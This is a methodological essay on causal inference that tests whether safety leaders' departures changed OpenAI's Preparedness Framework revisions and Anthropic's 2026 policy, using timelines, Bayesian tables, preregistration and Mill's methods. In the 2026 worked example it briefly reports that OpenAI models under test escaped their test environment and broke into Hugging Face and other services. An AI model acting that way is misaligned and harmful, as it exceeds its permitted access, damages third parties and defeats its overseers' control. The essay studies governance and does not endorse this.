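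Departures that almost happened could help as well. Levy cites a later study in which Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that didn't, reasoning that luck largely determines which attempts succeed. Only the successful ones were followed by changes in institutions and in the likelihood of war. The nearest equivalent would be to compare two safety leaders at different companies who both accepted outside jobs, one of whom had to stay because the new employer froze hiring. Both wanted to leave, so unhappiness with the executives would be a less likely explanation for a difference between their companies' later policies.

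Even an ideal exit of this kind only lets us compare the leader with a successor. Jones and Olken note that their test would find no effect if each leader resembled the last, however powerful they all were. A company that replaces a safety leader with an equally stubborn deputy may keep the clause, but that wouldn't show that the post is unimportant. One such exit also can't rule out coincidence. If a leader fell ill in March and the company dropped the clause in April, the illness would rule out a common cause of the exit and the change, but the company might have been about to drop the clause anyway. Only the drafts and messages from before March could show whether it was.

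## Worked example: OpenAI's framework revision of April 2025

Two people led OpenAI's Preparedness team between the first framework of December 2023 and the revision of April 2025, and both had moved to other jobs at the company before the revision came out. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had told staff he would take a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. Someone who had seen the announcement thought the new job was much less prominent than the old one. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024), chief executive Sam Altman said Candela and Lilian Weng would run the team in the meantime. Verdict quotes Altman as calling this "part of unifying our safety work".

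Candela announced his move on LinkedIn on 14 April 2025, the day before OpenAI published the new framework. He wrote that he had become an "intern" three weeks earlier because he wanted to build things again after years in management. That puts the move at about 24 March.

The spokesperson who described Candela as closely involved in the new version also told Obsolete that Candela would probably keep some role in preparedness. The recent restructuring had spread the Preparedness team's work across several teams and put all of OpenAI's safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had by then led for two months.

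### The two clauses, before and after

One of the changed clauses lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The 2023 framework let OpenAI release a model only if the company rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower, with no exception for competitors' actions.

In its list of changes, OpenAI says it is clarifying its focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. But the 2023 text had no clause on marginal risk. In a less noticed passage, the new framework also has the Safety Advisory Group consider the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. That passage doesn't repeat the conditions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns readers not to rely on the list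 of changes because it is incomplete.

The other clause concerns persuasion. In 2023 OpenAI graded models on a four-step scale:

| Rating | What the model's content can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as a typical op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent", with dramatic effects on elections |
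| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Under the earlier version, OpenAI would have had to withhold a model rated high for persuasion until safeguards lowered the rating. The 2025 version has no scale for persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It cited its definition of severe harm when it excluded persuasion. thezvi thought the only technical ground for excluding it was the last criterion, which Meta had proposed first.

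### Testing Candela's exit

If Candela's exit changed either clause, he must have preferred something closer to the old wording. Nobody has published evidence that he did. We can't infer that preference from his job either, because people who work on AI safety disagreed about both changes.

Goldman and Kahn collected many of the reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrading of persuasion a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. But an outside safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, since the risk is vague and hard to test before a release. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded that the race to the bottom was speeding up. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, yet it approves of the clause about rivals and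 says that dropping persuasion "seems right". A head of preparedness with those views could have stayed and approved both changes.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update. He objected to the removal of a third clause, a promise to test versions of a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to do better in dangerous areas. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had been ignoring that promise before removing it. In such a case, a researcher should find out who was in charge when the practice stopped, which may have been long before the text changed.

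OpenAI was still testing for persuasion in early 2025. In its *Deep research system card*, a safety report from 25 February 2025, the company rated its research tool "medium" for persuasion and wrote that it was "actively working to reconsider" its approach. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) had announced a revised framework for later in the year, with changes to its risk thresholds. So OpenAI had begun the revision and was reconsidering its approach to persuasion while Candela was still head of preparedness.

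These documents don't show that OpenAI had decided to drop persuasion. The February update still listed it among the risks the framework covered. In the system card, OpenAI said it wanted to "better assess" persuasion in the real world, where a campaign might reach the same person repeatedly over a long time. That sounds more like a plan to improve the tests than to drop them. Perhaps Candela wanted the better tests, and his colleagues dropped the category after he left.

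The drafting history makes it unlikely that the text changed because Candela left. If he was closely involved in preparing the framework, the draft he left behind probably reflected his views, and his colleagues would have had only about three weeks to reverse it. The spokesperson's remark about his role isn't decisive, because a company might exaggerate a departing manager's role to make a transition look orderly, but it is still the best public evidence about who wrote the new text.

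The five criteria give another rough date, because they draw partly on the framework Meta published on 3 February. The drafters therefore probably settled the criteria in the 71 days between then and 15 April, and Candela was in post for the first 49. They could have started work on the criteria earlier if Meta shared a draft, which is possible because both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

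| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Mądry, and Candela and Weng take over |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework |
| 7 February | OpenAI announces that it is revising its own |
| About mid-February | Agarwal starts leading the Safety Advisory Group |
| 25 February | OpenAI writes that it is reconsidering persuasion |
| About 24 March | Candela moves to the health care team |
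| 15 April | OpenAI publishes the new framework |

There is no similar record for the clause about rivals. OpenAI didn't mention such a clause in February, so it could have drafted the clause before or after Candela moved. The timing and the drafting role are the only evidence about his influence on it.

### Mądry's removal

Mądry is a better candidate in one respect, because he was running the Preparedness team when OpenAI published a framework that tracked persuasion. He had therefore at least accepted the category, and probably helped choose it. He may also have had more power than Candela. The former senior employee who spoke to Obsolete thought that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any power.

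The reasons for his removal are unclear. NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* notes that it came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman, so the letter didn't prompt it unless OpenAI knew the letter was coming. Altman described the new job as important research, and The Information's source considered it a step down, but neither account involves persuasion or competitors.

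The nine months between Mądry's removal and the revision do not rule out a causal link, because a framework changes only when somebody rewrites it, and losing a defender of the persuasion category might have no effect until then. But those months also gave other people time to start defending the category, and OpenAI kept testing for persuasion under Candela. For Mądry's removal to explain the deletion, he must have cared about persuasion more than Candela did and, had he stayed, have had enough influence in 2025 to keep it in the framework. No public evidence supports either condition.

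### The reorganisation before Candela's exit

The reorganisation could have caused both the exit and the revision. Around mid-February, Agarwal took over the Safety Advisory Group, which assessed every proposed change to the framework under the 2023 rules. If OpenAI moved control of the framework to Agarwal's group then, Candela may have lost his influence over the text five weeks before he changed jobs.

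The new text does show signs of the reorganisation. In 2023 OpenAI gave the Preparedness team the job of maintaining the framework and reporting on risks every month. The 2025 version doesn't mention a Preparedness team, and it describes the Safety Advisory Group's duties in more detail. These governance changes would be hard to explain without the reorganisation. They are much weaker evidence about persuasion, because a company can change who reviews a policy without changing what the policy covers.

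The order of events also fits this account poorly. OpenAI announced the revision on 7 February, about a week before Agarwal took over, if "two months" was exact. The reorganisation may have started earlier, since Altman was already talking about unifying safety work in July 2024. If so, Mądry's removal was one of its first steps, and the two candidate causes overlap.

In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), published on 24 March, Altman promoted Mark Chen to chief research officer, with a brief to advance both capability and safety and to "tightly integrate research and product development". This was exactly three weeks before Candela's post. But people who write "three weeks ago" rarely count the days, and Altman didn't mention Candela or the framework, so the coincidence is only straw-in-the-wind evidence.

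### Competition and the example of other companies

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. He had no inside knowledge of this decision, so his opinion adds little to the evidence. The clause's mention of rivals also doesn't show that rivalry led OpenAI to adopt it, because the clause would mention rivals whatever the reason for its adoption.

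Other companies' earlier policies are better evidence. A footnote in Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI cites that policy, so its drafters had clearly read it. The 2023 framework had covered persuasion, and thezvi had praised it for including a risk that the other companies' frameworks left out. Dropping persuasion therefore brought OpenAI into line with its competitors.

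OpenAI also had practical reasons to cut tests. It wanted automated evaluations that could keep up with more frequent releases, but one of its persuasion tests used 3,000 human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, to compare its models' arguments with those of Reddit users. The models already did better than roughly 80% to 90% of the human replies, and a "high" risk rating might have delayed a future release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised this kind of concern when she told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies stopped prioritising risks just as their models came close to posing them.

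All of this would apply whoever led the Preparedness team. Around the same time, some members of the European Parliament complained that the draft EU code had made tests for disinformation voluntary, so people outside OpenAI were also relaxing their approach to this risk. OpenAI later brought the subject back by listing "harmful manipulation" among the risks in the companion framework it wrote for newer laws. The company's coverage of manipulation seems to depend at least partly on what outsiders require.

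But a company can copy a competitor without giving in to competition. The drafters, possibly including Candela, may have read the other frameworks, concluded that persuasion didn't belong with bioweapons, and removed it without any pressure to release models faster.

### The arithmetic

These possibilities give five explanations for the removal of persuasion, worded so that only one can be true:

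- **Candela's exit.** Persuasion would have kept some place in the framework if Candela had stayed.
- **Mądry's removal.** It would have kept a place if Mądry had stayed, but Candela's staying would have made no difference.
- **Reorganisation.** The changes of early 2025 led to both Candela's exit and the deletion.
- **Competition.** OpenAI dropped persuasion to release models faster or to match its rivals, and would have done so under any of these people.
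- **Drafters' judgement.** The people writing the framework decided on the merits that persuasion didn't belong.

The table gives a range for how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. The ranges are judgements, except the 0.4 to 0.6 for timing. That is the rounded chance that some safety leader would have left in the three months before the revision anyway, and it depends on who counts as a safety leader. The last two columns show the results of applying Bayes' rule, starting with a 20% probability for each explanation.

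| Explanation | Timing of the exit | February documents | Candela's drafting role | Likeness to other frameworks | Probability at the midpoints | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candela's exit | 0.7–1.0 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.05–0.25 | 0.3–0.5 | 4% | 0.2–33% |
| Mądry's removal | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–0.5 | 18% | 2–69% |
| Reorganisation | 0.7–0.9 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 20% | 2–72% |
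| Competition | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 32% | 4–83% |
| Drafters' judgement | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–0.6 | 26% | 4–78% |

For Candela's exit, the midpoints multiply to 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.0153. The five products add up to 0.398, and 0.0153 divided by 0.398 is about 4%. If we add the evidence one piece at a time, the timing raises the probability from 20% to 27%, the February documents lower it to 16%, the drafting role lowers it to 5%, and the similarity to other frameworks lowers it to 4%.

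The evidence about the drafting role affects the probability most, and it rests on one remark by a spokesperson. If OpenAI would have made that remark regardless of the cause, that column should be left out, and the probability is 14%. The probability reaches its highest figure, 33%, only if every estimate is wrong in the direction that favours Candela's exit. Someone who started 60% sure that the exit was the cause, and split the rest equally among the other explanations, would end at 19%.

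The other four explanations are too close in probability to rank with confidence (last column). Equal starting probabilities also overstate the case for Mądry's removal and the reorganisation, which need more assumptions than the last two explanations. If the removal and the reorganisation each start with half the probability of each of the others, they fall to 11% and 12%.

The February documents contain no evidence about the clause on rivals, so that column is omitted. With the other midpoints unchanged, the estimates are 7% for Candela's exit, 17% for Mądry's removal, 22% for the reorganisation, 29% for competition and 24% for the drafters' judgement. The estimate for competition is probably a little low, since OpenAI cited the growing number of companies building advanced models as one of its reasons for the update.

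### Which of the five claims survives

In Candela's case, the evidence establishes only the weakest of the five claims about a departure, that he moved before OpenAI published the new framework. Both events may still have come from one decision, with a probability of about 20% for each clause, but nobody has produced a memo or a witness that connects them.

The exit could have affected the publication date, but a product launch explains it at least as well. thezvi notes that OpenAI published the framework right before it released o3, then its newest reasoning model. The two strongest claims are that the clause would have read differently, or would have stood, if Candela had stayed. Together, they have a combined probability of 4% for the persuasion clause and 7% for the clause about rivals. Mądry's removal remains a possible cause for both clauses, mainly because so little is known about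 what he defended.

The 2023 rules required a written case for any change to the framework. If OpenAI followed them, a written case for dropping persuasion should exist, and it could settle most of this question.

The date and author of the written case for the change would matter most. If Candela wrote or endorsed it before late March, that would almost rule out his exit as a cause. If it dates from April and he had turned down an earlier one, his exit would be the leading explanation. If Agarwal's group wrote it in February over the Preparedness team's objections, the reorganisation would be the most likely cause. An argument based on release schedules would point to competition. Testing the same explanation for Mądry would require an older document, such as a proposal from before July 2024 to drop persuasion, which failed because he objected.

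The case may not exist, since leadership could act without the advisory group. If it does exist, OpenAI's board should have received a copy.

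## Worked example: OpenAI's announced rewrite of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework again, but it did not publish the new text. In the roughly six weeks before the announcement, its head of safety systems had left, its models had broken into another company's computers, and its next model had possibly reached the framework's highest danger threshold. Any of these could explain the announcement. Because the new text has not been published, a researcher can still write down what each explanation predicts before reading it, which is no longer possible for the 2025 revision.

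### Building the sequence

WIRED reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain temporarily took over his post.

The Next Web places WIRED's report on a Friday, and Wong's Bloomberg summary, *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, is dated Saturday, 11 July, so WIRED published on 10 July. ThePrint's copy of the summary, *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), has 31 July at the top of the page. Using that date for the report would put Heidecke's exit three weeks too late.

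The order of the reorganisation and the exit matters more, because a reorganisation that came first could have caused the exit. One Next Web article gives both orders. WIRED, which had seen Chen's memo, put the reorganisation first, so that order is safer to assume.

The security incident is harder to date. Models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, says only that this happened in July. Heidecke may therefore have resigned before the incident or after it, possibly while executives knew of it but the public didn't.

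| Date in 2026 | Event | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| By 10 July | Chen puts safety under research, and Heidecke announces his exit | When executives decided on the reorganisation |
| July | The Hugging Face incident | The day, and when executives learned of it |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal leaves | The day and the reason |
| End of July | OpenAI reportedly disbands the Preparedness team | OpenAI denies it |
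| 7 August | OpenAI discloses that its Astra model may have reached Critical for cyberattacks | Little |
| By 18 August | Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness | The day and the reason |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that the framework will change | When executives decided this |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra under the April 2025 framework | Little |

Agarwal was running the Safety Advisory Group when OpenAI prepared the 2025 framework, so she may have known more than Heidecke about why each clause was there. Her exit is easy to overlook because Axios describes her only as someone who had previously led safety teams.

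### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the Financial Times report about the team. OpenAI denied the report a day later. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

A researcher can use the event without deciding who is right. Both sides agree that senior people inside different teams are responsible for separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether people organised this way are still a team, which depends partly on what "disbanded" means.

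The causal question depends more on whether anyone lost influence over the framework. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that Scandinaro no longer heads preparedness, though it names no source. Losing that post is a departure whether or not the team survives. It would be the third departure by a head of preparedness since May 2024, which would raise the rate from 0.9 to 1.3 a year and the chance of at least one in any three months from 19% to 27%.

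Some conclusions depend on the disputed part. Constantin wrote that no single team now has a full view of catastrophic risk. That would be a serious loss during a rewrite, because there might be nobody to defend clauses that apply to every kind of risk. If the researchers under Jain still meet and review drafts together, little has changed except their leader. The researcher should work through the case under each version, and try to settle the dispute only if the conclusions differ.

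OpenAI's companion framework may eventually show whether the company has abolished the post, which is on the framework's list of those who may propose updates. OpenAI would presumably have to remove an abolished post from that list, and it promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update. It may not consider the removal material, however, so an unchanged list would be weak evidence that the post still exists.

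### Three explanations for the decision to rewrite

The announcement and the eventual text are separate outcomes. For the announcement, the main explanations are:

- **Danger.** The incident and the Astra finding led OpenAI to rewrite the framework, and would have done so with every safety leader still in post.
- **Lost guardians.** The people who left had been protecting the old framework, and OpenAI would not have announced a rewrite if they had stayed.
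- **Reorganisation.** The executives who merged safety into research already meant to replace the framework, and the same plan led to the exits.

OpenAI's stated reasons match the danger explanation. It named the incident and the evidence about Astra, added that its internal research was progressing fast, and mentioned no departures. But it would probably have written much the same under the other two explanations. The incident and the Astra evidence were already public and alarming, so a safety announcement that left them out would have looked odd. If OpenAI had a 95% chance of naming them under the danger explanation and an 85% chance under lost guardians, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1 in favor of danger. Someone who thought lost guardians 20% likely, and danger the only alternative, would lower that 20% to 18%.

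According to Forlini, OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is weak evidence either way, because it concerns the safeguards rather than the framework, and because a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to present its plans as more than a response to an embarrassment.

The wording appears to give the reorganisation explanation some support. In July Chen wanted safety work "integrated with frontier-model development" and involved earlier in decisions. In August OpenAI promised a framework that would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. These sound like parts of one plan, but the incident happened during testing, before any release, so it also gave OpenAI a reason to write rules for that stage. Chen's memo also told staff that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence". Faster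 progress could have led to the reorganisation, the Astra finding and the rewrite, even if the reorganisation caused neither of the other two.

The best evidence for the danger explanation is OpenAI's statement of April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Because the statement predates the 2026 departures, OpenAI can't have written it to hide their effect. OpenAI then disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it announced the rewrite 11 days later.

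The short time between the finding and the announcement can be weighed in the same way as the time between a departure and a revision. If the exits alone had made the rewrite possible, the announcement might have come at any time in the next six months, with about a one-in-six chance of falling within a month of the finding. If the finding prompted the rewrite, that chance might be five in six. The timing is therefore five times as likely if the finding prompted the rewrite, which lowers the probability of the lost-guardians explanation from 18% to about 4%.

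If the finding was a pretext, it was an expensive one, because OpenAI delayed its most capable model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed the company had told the administration about the delay. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The calculation does not rule out a combined explanation, in which the finding gave OpenAI a reason to rewrite the framework and the departures removed the people who would have resisted. That explanation also predicts an announcement soon after the finding. But it requires that Heidecke, Agarwal or Scandinaro would have defended the old text even after a model might have passed its highest threshold, and it seems more likely that they would have wanted a new one. The incident and the finding may each have been enough to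 cause the rewrite, a case of overdetermination, which would make the departures less necessary.

The reorganisation explanation is harder to judge. The clear-out of executives before the planned stock market listing may explain the timing of the exits, but it is not obviously connected to the framework. Evidence that OpenAI was already planning a new framework before the incident would connect them, but no such plan is public.

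OpenAI made the announcement the day after the news about the Preparedness team, and it may have added the promise to "evolve" the framework in response. Its engineers had spent weeks on the safeguards described in the post, but the promise is a single sentence that someone could have added overnight. A saved draft from before 17 August would show whether the sentence was already there.

### Departures can also make a policy stricter

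The stricter safeguards that OpenAI announced in August 2026 don't show that the departures had no effect. They may seem to, because people usually suspect that a departure loosened a policy.

One way departures can cause a policy change is by alarming the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused some of its work. If executives were worried about this, the exits could have helped cause the announcement by making it more urgent to reassure the remaining staff. Freedman is an outsider and was talking about the pause more than the framework, so his argument is only a lead. To test it, researchers could look for messages about staff retention from the weeks before 18 August.

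The other is that a clause can be stricter than before and still looser than it would have been if Heidecke had stayed. Suppose Heidecke had been asking for a rule that OpenAI must stop training a Critical model until its board agrees to continue, and the new framework requires only the chief executive's agreement. The new rule might be an improvement on the 2025 text, and Heidecke's exit might still have weakened it. The researcher could not detect that by comparing the old and new frameworks, and would need proposals or comments from before the exit.

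So the departures can affect the text even if they had nothing to do with the decision to rewrite it. A full rewrite reopens every clause, including ones that nobody had a reason to change before. The Astra finding may explain why OpenAI is rewriting the document, but the people who work on the rewrite determine what happens to the clauses on biology.

### Has the new version appeared?

OpenAI seems not to have published the rewrite by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows that the company released Astra in September under the existing framework. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which set out early guidelines for the evidence it should have before continuing a large training run. The company wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 10 November, the newest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page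 covered other topics, such as a cybersecurity model and protections for teenagers. On 18 November, the company explained its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but did not present it as a new Preparedness Framework.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has been making the decisions that the new text is meant to govern. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released its first Critical model six days later. Practice is changing before the text does, as it did with the earlier promise to test fine-tuned models, so parts of the new framework will probably describe what staff have been doing for months. For those parts, the researcher should look for causes in August and September rather than in the weeks before publication.

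### Preregistration

Once the new text is published, every explanation will seem to fit it. If the text is stricter, the danger explanation will look obvious, and if it is looser, people will point to the safety leaders' departures. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering their study. Before they see the text, they write down what they expect and how they will judge the result, then deposit a dated copy with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, where they can't quietly alter it.

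Medical researchers adopted the practice for clinical trials. A trial may measure twenty outcomes, and a drug that does nothing will often appear to improve one of them by chance. Researchers who had to name the main outcome beforehand can't switch to that one later.

The practice fits qualitative research less well. A researcher tracing a decision often finds a document nobody knew existed, or learns from an interview that the original question was wrong, so a plan that forbade changes would make the research worse. Qualitative plans therefore usually work as a dated record of the researcher's expectations. The researcher lists the explanations, the sources to search and what each likely finding would mean. The researcher may revise the plan if each revision is dated and explained.

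Researchers should estimate likelihoods before seeing the evidence because, after reading a clause, it is very easy to decide that one would have expected it. Some people object that the order shouldn't matter, since Bayes' rule treats a likelihood ratio the same whether the researcher thought of it before or after seeing the evidence. But the researcher still has to supply the likelihoods. A more practical objection is that most qualitative research concerns the past, so researchers already know how things turned out. In this case they don't fully know, which puts them in a position close to Checkel's when he made predictions about meetings whose minutes were still secret.

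For OpenAI's rewrite, a useful plan would settle several matters in advance:

- **What counts as the new framework.** OpenAI could put its rules for training in a separate document and leave the old framework in force, as it did with the companion framework in May. The plan should say whether that counts.
- **What to compare it with.** The baseline is the April 2025 text. There, OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, whatever its plans for release.
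- **Who decides what is stricter.** Two readers could compare the old and new wording of each clause without knowing which is which. If they disagree, the clause counts as unclear.
- **When to stop waiting.** If OpenAI has published nothing by, for example, 18 August 2027, the researcher should report that instead of extending the deadline.

### Predictions about the text

The explanations need slightly different wording for the text than for the announcement. Under the danger explanation, the incident and the finding account for the changes, and the text would be the same if the safety leaders had stayed. Under the lost guardians explanation, at least one clause would have been stricter if they had stayed. Under the reorganisation explanation, the plan to merge safety into research shaped the text and led to the exits, and a leader who stayed couldn't have changed the text.

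The table gives a judgement, as of early December 2026, of how likely each change would be under each explanation.

| Change in the new text | Danger | Lost guardians | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds requirements that apply during training | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| It softens the duty to halt development at Critical | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| It loosens a clause unrelated to cyberattacks or training | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
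| It gives research executives a formal role in approving safeguards | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

New requirements for training are nearly useless as a test, because OpenAI has already announced them. A clause on outside review would have the same problem, because OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to involve external organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four of them in November.

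A softer duty to halt would attract the most attention, but it would be weaker evidence of the departure's influence than it seems. The duty placed no burden on OpenAI until a model came near Critical. Now that one has passed the threshold, executives have a strong reason to soften the duty, whoever is head of safety.

A loosened clause on an unrelated subject, such as biological weapons, would be much better evidence, because neither the incident nor the Astra finding gives OpenAI a reason to relax its biology rules. Such a change would suggest that someone used the rewrite to remove a clause they had long disliked, and that nobody stopped them. It would also fit the reorganisation explanation, though less well.

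The approval rules are the best test of the reorganisation explanation. The Next Web reported in July that critics of the merger feared a safety team inside research would have less leverage to delay a product. If the new framework has research executives approving safeguards for models that their own teams build, the merger has affected the text. If the approval rules stay the same, the merger may have changed only the reporting lines.

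This illustration of the scoring starts with 60% for danger, 15% for lost guardians and 25% for reorganisation, and uses only the last two rows of the table. Lost guardians starts higher than the 4% it had for the announcement because a rewrite exposes so many clauses. The calculation treats the two changes as independent under each explanation.

| Unrelated clause loosened? | Research executives approve safeguards? | Danger | Lost guardians | Reorganisation |
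|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 44% | 8% | 49% |
| Yes | No | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| Yes | Yes | 17% | 25% | 58% |

Even the most favourable result leaves lost guardians at 39%, slightly behind danger. The text can show that a clause became looser, but not that Heidecke, Agarwal or Scandinaro would have defended it, and nothing public shows which clauses any of them cared about. The plan should therefore also include a prediction about internal documents. If lost guardians is right and OpenAI's internal comments ever come out in court, they should show that at least one of the three objected to loosening that clause, and that the proposal stalled until that person left.

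## Comparing companies: Anthropic's 2026 revision and other negative cases

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. Fifteen days later the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough. That gap was shorter than the three weeks between Candela's move and OpenAI's revision, so the Anthropic case may seem to confirm the OpenAI one.

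Anthropic's 2026 revision doesn't support the claim that a safety leader's departure causes a policy change, mainly because Anthropic had been working on the revision for about a year. A few comparisons between companies can still refute sweeping claims, such as that a departure always leads to a revision, and can suggest explanations that a researcher who studied only OpenAI would miss. They are much less useful for establishing what caused any one revision.

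### Mill's methods

John Stuart Mill set out the classic rules for such comparisons in 1843. In the method of agreement, the researcher collects cases with the same outcome and looks for a circumstance they share. If they share only one, it is the cause or the effect of that outcome. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with one that doesn't but matches it in every other respect except one. That difference is the effect, the cause or "an indispensable part of the cause".

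Sekhon (2004) explains in *Quality Meets Quantity* that both methods work by elimination. The method of difference is stronger, but it is best suited to a laboratory, where an experimenter can remove the suspected cause and put it back. Nobody can return Candela to his post and rerun the spring of 2025. Researchers who compare existing companies are usually applying the method of agreement twice, once to the companies that revised and once to those that didn't. Mill treated this as a separate and clearly inferior method.

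OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026 both revised their policies soon after a safety leader left. Both also faced strong competitors, released models frequently and operated under a federal government with little interest in regulating them. The method of agreement therefore leaves at least four possible causes, and adding more AI companies probably wouldn't rule out many of them.

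Anthropic once loosened its policy without losing anyone, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that Candela's exit mattered. Mill criticized the same mistake in people who applied his methods to the affairs of nations. He wrote that someone who asks how a cause can have helped one country to prosper when another prospered without it "should be sent back to learn the elements" of an easier science.

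### Lieberson's objection

In *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued that researchers who apply Mill's methods to a few cases have to make four assumptions: the cause always produces its effect, the researcher measures everything correctly, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. He thought these assumptions were normally inappropriate for social processes.

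Four invented companies show what can go wrong. Suppose a company drops a safety clause either if it has a strong competitor and has lost its safety leader, or if it has had a serious incident.

| Company | Safety leader left | Strong competitor | Serious incident | Dropped the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | No | No |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes |

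Under the method of difference, comparing A with B points to the departure as the cause, while comparing A with C points to the competitor. Both answers are incomplete because the two causes work only together. The method of agreement does worse because it rules out every real cause. A and D both dropped the clause but share none of the three circumstances, so the method eliminates all three.

A single measurement error can also ruin the analysis. If A reassigned its safety leader quietly, as OpenAI did with Mądry, and the researcher missed it, A would seem to have dropped the clause without a departure. The researcher would then reject the true explanation.

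The assumption that causes always produce their effects is the least plausible of the four here. Suppose a departure raised the chance of a looser clause from 10% to 40%. That is a large effect, yet six in ten companies that lost a leader would still keep the clause, and each would appear to refute the causal claim.

### What survives the objection

Savolainen's reply to Lieberson, *The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples*, defended Mill's methods directly. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argued instead that critics such as Lieberson were judging historical research by the standards of statistics, although such research aims to explain particular outcomes rather than estimate an average effect. Richer countries, for example, are more likely to be democracies, but this doesn't help explain why India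 became a democracy while it was poor.

They argue that one or two cases can be enough to rule out a claim that something is necessary or sufficient, but not to confirm it. The researcher then has to use process tracing to decide among the remaining explanations. They also argue that measurement error is easier to correct with few cases, because a researcher with three can check each one until the facts are right, which nobody can do with three thousand.

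This is a good defence of the research Mahoney and Terrie describe, but it concedes a lot. If process tracing does most of the work, it is fair to ask what the comparison contributes. Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, concludes that it contributes almost nothing to causal inference directly. Write Y₁,T for what happens at company 1 with a departure and Y₁,C for what would have happened there without one. The effect of the departure is:

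Y₁,T − Y₁,C

Nobody can observe Y₁,C, the outcome at the first company if the departure had not happened, so a researcher who compares two companies substitutes Y₂,C, the outcome at a second company that had no departure. The answer is right only if Y₁,C = Y₂,C.

Seawright tests this on two conservative American billionaires. David Koch was fairly open about his politics and John Menard was not, perhaps because customers could boycott Menard's chain of shops. The two also differed in family background, home city and charitable giving, any of which might explain the contrast. Even identical twins with different businesses would differ in ways that might matter, and AI companies are much less alike than twins. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic on persuasion fails because Anthropic's policy had no persuasion category to drop.

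Seawright still thinks researchers should compare cases, because comparison can clarify concepts, show how widely a cause operates and suggest what makes it stronger or weaker. The concept of a revision needs clarifying. One of Anthropic's eight revisions amended a footnote and another replaced the whole document, so a count that treats them as equal measures very little.

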